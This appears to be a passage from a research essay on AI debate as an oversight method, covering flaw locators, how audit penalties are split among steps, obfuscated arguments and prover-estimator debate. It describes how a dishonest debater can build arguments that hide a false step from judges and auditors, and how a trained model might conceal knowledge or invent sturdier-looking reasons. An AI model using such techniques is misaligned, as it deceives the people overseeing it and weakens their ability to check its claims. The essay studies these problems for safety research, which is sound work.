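The human figures measure agreement between labellers, not accuracy. If the first three people disagreed, a fourth and if necessary a fifth labelled the solution, until three labels matched. This took an average of 3.8 people on the hardest problems, so about a fifth of the individual labels differed from the final one, compared with about an eighth on the easiest problems. People agreed much more readily on correct solutions, and the first three labels matched for 80% to 96% of them. So even in mathematics, a single auditor who is right about the verdict may name the wrong step, and a second opinion on the location would be useful.

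Flawed steps are easier to find in mathematics partly because a solution contains nearly everything needed to check it. To tell whether an agent had overlooked information or the information was missing, the Who&When experts sometimes had to visit the websites the agent had used. Mathematics also has large collections of step labels for training. The GPRM locator, trained only on mathematics, found the earliest error in 54.0% of failed agent runs, compared with an average of 69.5% across the four rows of the table. A debugging method built on GPT-4.1 found it in 45.0%.

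GPRM reads the steps after the one it is judging as well as those before it. It named a wrong step in 37.6% of cases when tested without the later steps, and in 15.7% with them. Later steps can show, for example, that an odd-looking move was a useful detour. A locator working on a finished debate can also read to the end and take Bob's replies into account.

The flawed step is probably harder to find in the bridge debate than in these solutions, because nothing Alice says shows that "355" is false. The mathematics scores are a fair guide to how reliably errors of reasoning can be found, but they probably overstate how reliably errors of fact can be found.

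There is less evidence from other fields. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of long solutions to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts either confirmed that a solution was right or marked its errors. On some tasks, experts did better than the best models of early 2025. Recchia and colleagues also point out that most research on debate measures only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. By that measure, a judge who rejected Alice's argument because of rust would count as correct, although the rust was not the problem.

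### Bob as a free locator

Bob already reads Alice's whole argument and tries to find fault with it, so using his objections to locate the flaw would add no work for the auditors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when a critic's objections help a judge. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In a comparison condition, the strong model defended its solution to the judge without a critic.

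The critic improved the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without checking it. With gpt-oss models, for instance, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a trainer can test whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic.

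The critics in these experiments rarely invented flaws. Most of their mistakes were endorsements of bad solutions. But they had no training as debaters, and the rules allowed them to agree. Training can remove this honesty, as it did for Google DeepMind's critic, which learned almost never to concede. These experiments also measured only verdicts, so they don't show how often a critic that rightly objected had found the actual error.

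In the bridge debate, Bob would be bad at locating the flawed step. After the audit reported a flaw, the trainer would look up which statement Bob had attacked and penalize Alice's true statement about rust.

Bob often misses the flaw in the debates where Alice fools the judge, which are the ones where the audit penalty has to counteract the judge's reward. Suppose Bob names the flaw in 70% of flawed debates, the judge sides with him in 90% of those, and Alice wins whenever he misses it. Out of 100 flawed debates, Alice wins 37, and Bob named the flaw in only 7 of those. His accuracy is therefore 70% over all flawed debates but 19% over the ones Alice won.

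Bob could still save the auditors time by naming the step he thinks is false before the audit, so they can check it first. If he earned 1 point for a confirmed flaw and lost 3 for a false accusation, naming a step would raise his expected score only if he was right more than 75% of the time. At an audit rate of 1%, these stakes would have to be about a hundred times higher to keep them from being outweighed by the votes he can win with an invented flaw. The higher stakes would add to the noise that rare penalties already cause.

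### What a wrong location costs

Suppose one of the ten steps in Alice's argument is false and the penalty is 100 points. Equal blame takes 10 points from each step. If a locator is right 14.2% of the time and the trainer puts the whole penalty on the step it selects, the false step loses 14.2 points on average. That is slightly better than equal blame, but 85.8% of the time a true step loses 100 points and the false one loses nothing.

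Judged by this average alone, a locator beats equal blame if its accuracy is above 1/n, where n is the number of steps. Here that is 10%. But the average ignores how concentrated the mistakes are, and a single large penalty can dominate a training update. Squared error takes this into account. For each step, subtract the share of the penalty it deserved (1 for the false step and 0 for the others) from the share it received, square the difference, and add up the results. For a locator with accuracy q, this gives

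$$E_{\text{equal}}=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^2+(n-1)\frac{1}{n^2}=1-\frac1n,\qquad E_{\text{named}}=2(1-q)$$

The factor of 2 appears because a wrong location makes two mistakes, sparing the false step and charging a true one. The locator does better than equal blame when

$$q>\frac{n+1}{2n}$$

which is 55% for ten steps and approaches 50% for long arguments.

The trainer can also split the penalty according to the locator's confidence. Let p with the subscript i be the probability that step i is the false one, and w the share of the penalty that the trainer gives it. The expected squared error is

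$$\mathbb{E}[E]=1-\sum_i p_i^2+\sum_i (w_i-p_i)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the trainer's choice, and it is zero when each step's penalty is proportional to the probability that it is the flawed one. If the probabilities are right, this split is never worse than penalizing all steps equally or giving one step the whole penalty. The table compares the three splits for ten steps, assuming that the locator favors one step and divides the remaining probability evenly among the other nine.

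| Locator's accuracy | Equal blame | Whole penalty on the named step | Split by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2% | 0.90 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 46.7% | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.75 |
| 55% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

By this measure, fully penalizing the step that GPT-4o picks when reading step by step (14.2% accuracy) is almost twice as bad as having no locator. At CoLFA's accuracy on Who&When, fully penalizing the picked step is still slightly worse than equal blame, but splitting the penalty is better. The mathematics locators are accurate enough for either method to beat equal blame. Splitting helps most at middling accuracies, because a poor locator provides little information and a very good one leaves little doubt about which step is flawed.

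Splitting the penalty puts more points on true steps on average, but in smaller amounts each time. At 70% accuracy, true steps receive an average of 50 points with splitting, compared with 30 when the named step takes the whole penalty. A trainer who can average over many penalties should therefore prefer to put the whole penalty on the named step, but one who sees a penalty every second training step should probably split it.

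The split also depends on how well the locator's confidence matches its accuracy. If a locator puts 90% on one step but is right only half the time, the error rises from 0.72 to 0.90, which is the error from blaming every step equally. The trainer can measure this overconfidence on transcripts with known flaws and scale the confidence down.

A locator's mistakes average out over many penalties if they are scattered at random, but a weak locator needs far more penalties than an accurate one. Suppose the same ten claims, one of them false, recur in many flawed debates. At 14.2% accuracy, the false claim receives the penalty 14.2% of the time and each true claim 9.5% of the time. It takes about 430 penalties for the difference between the false claim and any particular true one to reach twice its standard error. At 55% accuracy, it takes six. If 1% of debates are audited and one in ten is flawed,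 the weaker locator needs about 430,000 debates and the stronger one about 6,000.

As with an audit predictor, repetition doesn't correct mistakes that always fall on the same step. If a locator is right 40% of the time and otherwise blames the stress calculation, the calculation loses 60 points on average and the false figure loses 40. Such a locator has to be right more than half the time to penalize the false figure more than the calculation, however many steps the argument has. Bob's mistakes are probably of this kind, because he attacks whatever the judge is most willing to doubt.

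## What if nobody knows which step is false?

A locator can help only if somebody can tell the flawed step from the sound ones. In an obfuscated argument, nobody can, even though both debaters know the conclusion is false. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

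### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. She picks a number X and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it, choosing X so that both claims look equally likely. Bob can run a quick test that proves factors exist, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But if he could reliably say which, he could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that.

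The general recipe works for any false conclusion F. Alice picks a statement A that she thinks has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims: A, and "if A, then F". The second claim is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise. To defend each claim X, she then picks another uncertain statement B and claims "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Each round doubles the number of claims and leaves exactly one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and someone who knows nothing about the chosen statements can only give each a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the false one.

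So Bob's best reply is that each step is probably correct but the argument is still wrong. This sounds weak, and a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument. In the RSA example, Bob's own proof that factors exist relies on a lemma about the test, and Alice can answer that some step of that proof must be wrong, although she can't tell which.

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would distinguish the dishonest arguments from the honest ones. The dishonest arguments are long and need every step to be true, but the honest arguments shared both features. Two honest arguments each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any final claim was between about 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

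Some evidence suggests that this is a common problem, but there isn't much of it. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically.

### Twenty checks of a thousand steps

Suppose Alice now defends the bridge with a calculation of 1,000 steps, all of them necessary and one of them false. An auditor who checks 20 steps at random has a 20/1,000, or 2%, chance of finding the false one. The auditor would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding it.

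Finding no flaw also provides almost no reassurance. If the auditor initially thought the calculation was equally likely to contain one flaw or none, 20 clean checks lower the probability of a flaw from 50% to 49.5%. An argument whose conclusion holds unless at least 50 steps are false is much easier to test, because if it had that many false steps, 20 checks would catch at least one about 64% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or would be right unless it contained many flaws.

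The theory of debate looks far more favourable when Bob can find the error. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that is wrong. With 1,024 gates, the judge can decide the debate by reading thirteen bits, ten to see which gate Bob chose and three to check it. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't cover a Bob who can't find the wrong gate because he can't factor RSA-2048.

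A load test on the bridge may still show that the conclusion is false. It is then unclear what the penalty should discourage, because Alice may have had no more reason to doubt the false step than any of the other 999.

If she chose her conclusion first and then built an argument for it, a fairly good answer is to put the penalty on the conclusion, which the trainer can do using only the verdict. Any complete argument for a false conclusion contains a false step, so she was already going to get the penalty for a failed audit once she had written "the bridge is safe", and the true advantage of every later step is zero. If she says "safe" 60% of the time and "unsafe" otherwise, and auditors check every debate, the word "safe" has an advantage of −40, the same as the false figure in the original example.

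This doesn't work if the trainer tells Alice which side to defend, since she then has no choice to learn from. It also doesn't work if she reasons her way to the conclusion in good faith, because then the false step did cause the mistake, and the trainer is back to dividing the blame among 1,000 candidates.

### Charging for doubt and for confidence

As before, the best division by squared error gives each step a share proportional to its probability of being the flawed one. Here all the steps are equally likely to be the flawed one, so each gets 0.1 of the 100 points, and the true steps together get 99.9. The method would work better if some steps were more doubtful than others. If ten rough estimates together had half of the total probability of error, they would get five points each. But a debater who follows the recipe above picks claims that all look equally doubtful.

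A debater who can't locate the flaw may still know how likely the conclusion is to be true, so the trainer could ask for that probability and penalise exaggeration. But giving the win to whoever was closer to the outcome can reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano imagine a claim that is 98% likely to be true. If the honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

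Their remedy is a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best average score by stating her real belief. One such rule scores her by the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. If she believes a claim is 98% likely but says 99.99%, she gains 0.02 when it is true and loses 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. Like the audits, the rule relies on a rare but relatively large penalty.

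Scoring Alice's confidence in individual steps would miss the problem. She can say that each of her 1,000 steps is 99.9% likely to be true and be perfectly calibrated, because 999 of them are true. Only her confidence in the conclusion is wrong. Suppose auditors deduct 100 times the squared error of her confidence in the conclusion, and conclusions of this kind are true 40% of the time. She loses an average of 54 points per audit if she says 95%, and 24 if she says 40%. At a 1% audit rate, honesty reduces her average penalty by 0.3 points per debate. If sounding certain wins over the judge and earns her a full point, the multiplier has to exceed 330 for honesty to be the better strategy.

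This penalty is attractive because the trainer knows where to apply it. The trainer can penalize the words that state Alice's confidence and leave the 1,000 steps alone, and a load test provides all the information needed. However, the penalty doesn't stop Alice from defending a false conclusion at 40% confidence, and it relies on the judge to discount what she says.

### Charging whoever chose the steps

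Alice also decided how to break the argument down, and she might have chosen steps that somebody could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a way to hold her responsible for that choice. Bob makes up a problem of the same kind as her steps and keeps the answer secret. For RSA-2048, he multiplies two large primes of his own and asks a copy of Alice that has not seen the debate whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy claims to know and gets it wrong, Alice has relied on a kind of claim that she can't judge.

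Bob's problem has to be indistinguishable from the real ones, or Alice could treat it differently. Some kinds of problem are easy to make up with a known solution. If the task is to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a given output, Bob can pick the input first and calculate the output. If the rules fix the output in advance, he can't do this, and making up a solved problem is as hard as solving one. A reader also objected that the copy could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this would count against Alice only if the two problems were known to be similarly hard, and that nobody knew how to state that condition in a useful form.

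A rougher version might still be useful in training. The trainer could plant an error in a correct calculation of 1,000 steps and ask a fresh copy of Alice to find it. If copies rarely find such errors, Alice's assurance that her own calculation has none is weak evidence, and the trainer has grounds to penalise the choice of that format. The test needs no audits, because the trainer knows where the error is. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and nobody seems to have tried this in debate training.

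### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed proposal removes the need for Bob to find the flaw at all. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, introduced a protocol where Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is. The original proof contained an error, which three new co-authors found and fixed. The corrected version is in Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and runs as follows:

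1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward for agreeing with an answer drawn at random from Bob's probability.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
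4. A program draws a set of true and false values from Bob's probabilities and works out whether they make the current claim true. Alice gains if the result departs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it departs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the process repeats from the second step. In the last round, the human judge decides whether the claim is true.

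Alice's payoff in each round is

$$r_k=\rho^{-k}\,a_k\,(m_k-\hat p_k)$$

where k counts down to 0 in the last round. The term a is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 otherwise. The probability that Bob had already given the current claim is p̂, and m is 1 if the draw (or, in the last round, the judge) makes the claim true and 0 if not. The constant ρ is greater than 1, so later rounds count for more. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

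Suppose the bridge is unsafe and Alice defends it with ten subclaims, all of them necessary. Bob says that the bridge has a 0% chance of being safe. He can't find the flaw, so he says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Every draw from these probabilities contains one false subclaim, which makes the bridge unsafe, as he said, and Alice gains nothing. If she picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% chance of it being true is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. Bob can therefore keep Alice from coming out ahead on average with only a vague doubt, which he couldn't do in an ordinary debate.

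This is also a form of credit assignment. Each round has its own payoff, which depends on one of Bob's probabilities and on Alice's prediction about it. A trainer could apply each payoff to the words that produced it, so no true subclaim would have to be penalized because another was false.

### What stability rules out

Bob can use the same numbers dishonestly. If the bridge is safe and all ten subclaims are true, he can still say 0% and insist that one of the ten is false. The draw matches his answer again. In the last round, Alice picks any subclaim, says "too low" and gains 0.1. Bob was completely wrong about the bridge, but he loses only a tenth of a point because he spread his error over the ten subclaims.

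The proof therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and any set of errors in which each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a more stable example, in which a drug works if most studies support it. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

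If an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable through d levels of subclaims, she earns at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

on average, whatever Bob does. Against any given Alice there is also a Bob who holds her average to this amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Lying therefore costs her reward. With three levels of ten subclaims, which gives 1,000 final claims, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 if ρ is 4, but only 1/10,000 if every claim is necessary. A signal that small is of little practical use. A trainer who sets ρ lower than a true argument needs will end up rejecting that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the price of safety, because the protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

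Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, praised the technical work but objected that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. Those were honest arguments in which errors accumulate, and the stability condition excludes them, along with any proof that needs all its steps. Barnes also thought that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, since the recipe for building them may not work for arbitrary claims. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that it is an open question how often stable arguments exist. They can show that enough independent evidence produces one, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

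Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the bridge example, she could defend the unsafe bridge, pick the false subclaim herself and say Bob's 90% is too high. She would gain 0.9 for an argument she knew was wrong. Irving replied that the proof assumes both debaters have the same knowledge, as they might if they were copies of one model. He said it would fail if Alice were stronger.

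The proof also only shows that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which a real trainer doesn't have. The bound on his size grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For two subclaims that factor is 64, and for ten it is about a billion.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) ran what they describe as the first full experiment with the protocol. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about long passages, using larger commercial models in place of the human judge. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover barely changed during training. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

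Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn. That may be right, but models this small, with shallow debates and a noisy judge, would probably have struggled with any protocol. Guan and Hou acknowledge most of these limits, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments. Their experiment shows that the protocol is hard to get working, but it doesn't show that a working version would fail.

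### Should training discourage long arguments?

Rejecting unstable arguments deliberately trains Alice to avoid a style of argument. A trainer could get a similar but cruder effect by keeping the whole-transcript penalty and letting it push Alice away from arguments with 1,000 necessary steps. There is a case for this when nobody can find the false step. Alice chose the format and could have chosen another, but she couldn't have avoided a flaw she couldn't see. The format is also part of the problem, since it made the flaw impossible to find. Kenton and colleagues defend being similarly strict in their own debates, where Alice's solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing because Bob has an advantage.

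Audits can also discourage long arguments for false conclusions without discouraging those for true ones. In the earlier example of two styles, auditors penalised any false claim, so the detailed style lost points even when its conclusions were right. Suppose instead that they penalise only false conclusions, with 1% audits and a penalty of 100, and that Alice can earn half a point by admitting that she can't settle the question. If her long arguments always convince the judge, each earns her on average 1 minus the share of them that have false conclusions. Training favours long arguments as long as that share is below half. If Alice can tell which of her conclusions are true, she can keep defending those at full length without being penalised.

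If Alice can't find a better argument, training with a false share of 60% would teach her to give up on every question of this kind, including the 40% she had right. Some of those right answers may have no better argument. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justifiably 90% sure of many more things than they could prove to a layperson at 90%, because their confidence comes from long experience rather than a chain of steps. They think that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough to verify. Barnes mentions the example of a model that has learned to translate from untranslated text alone. Such a model may be right about a sentence but have no argument to offer a judge who doesn't know the language. If Alice were trained to avoid fragile arguments, she would keep such knowledge to herself or make up a sturdier-looking reason for it.

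Length alone is the wrong thing to penalise, because the case for discouraging an argument applies only when the argument needs every step and nobody can check them all. Barnes and Christiano note that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters can write out their arguments in full and a model can check them for errors. A proof of 1,000 necessary steps is then no worse than one of ten. A penalty on the whole transcript doesn't separate checkable arguments from uncheckable ones, so the trainer would have to exempt the checkable ones explicitly.
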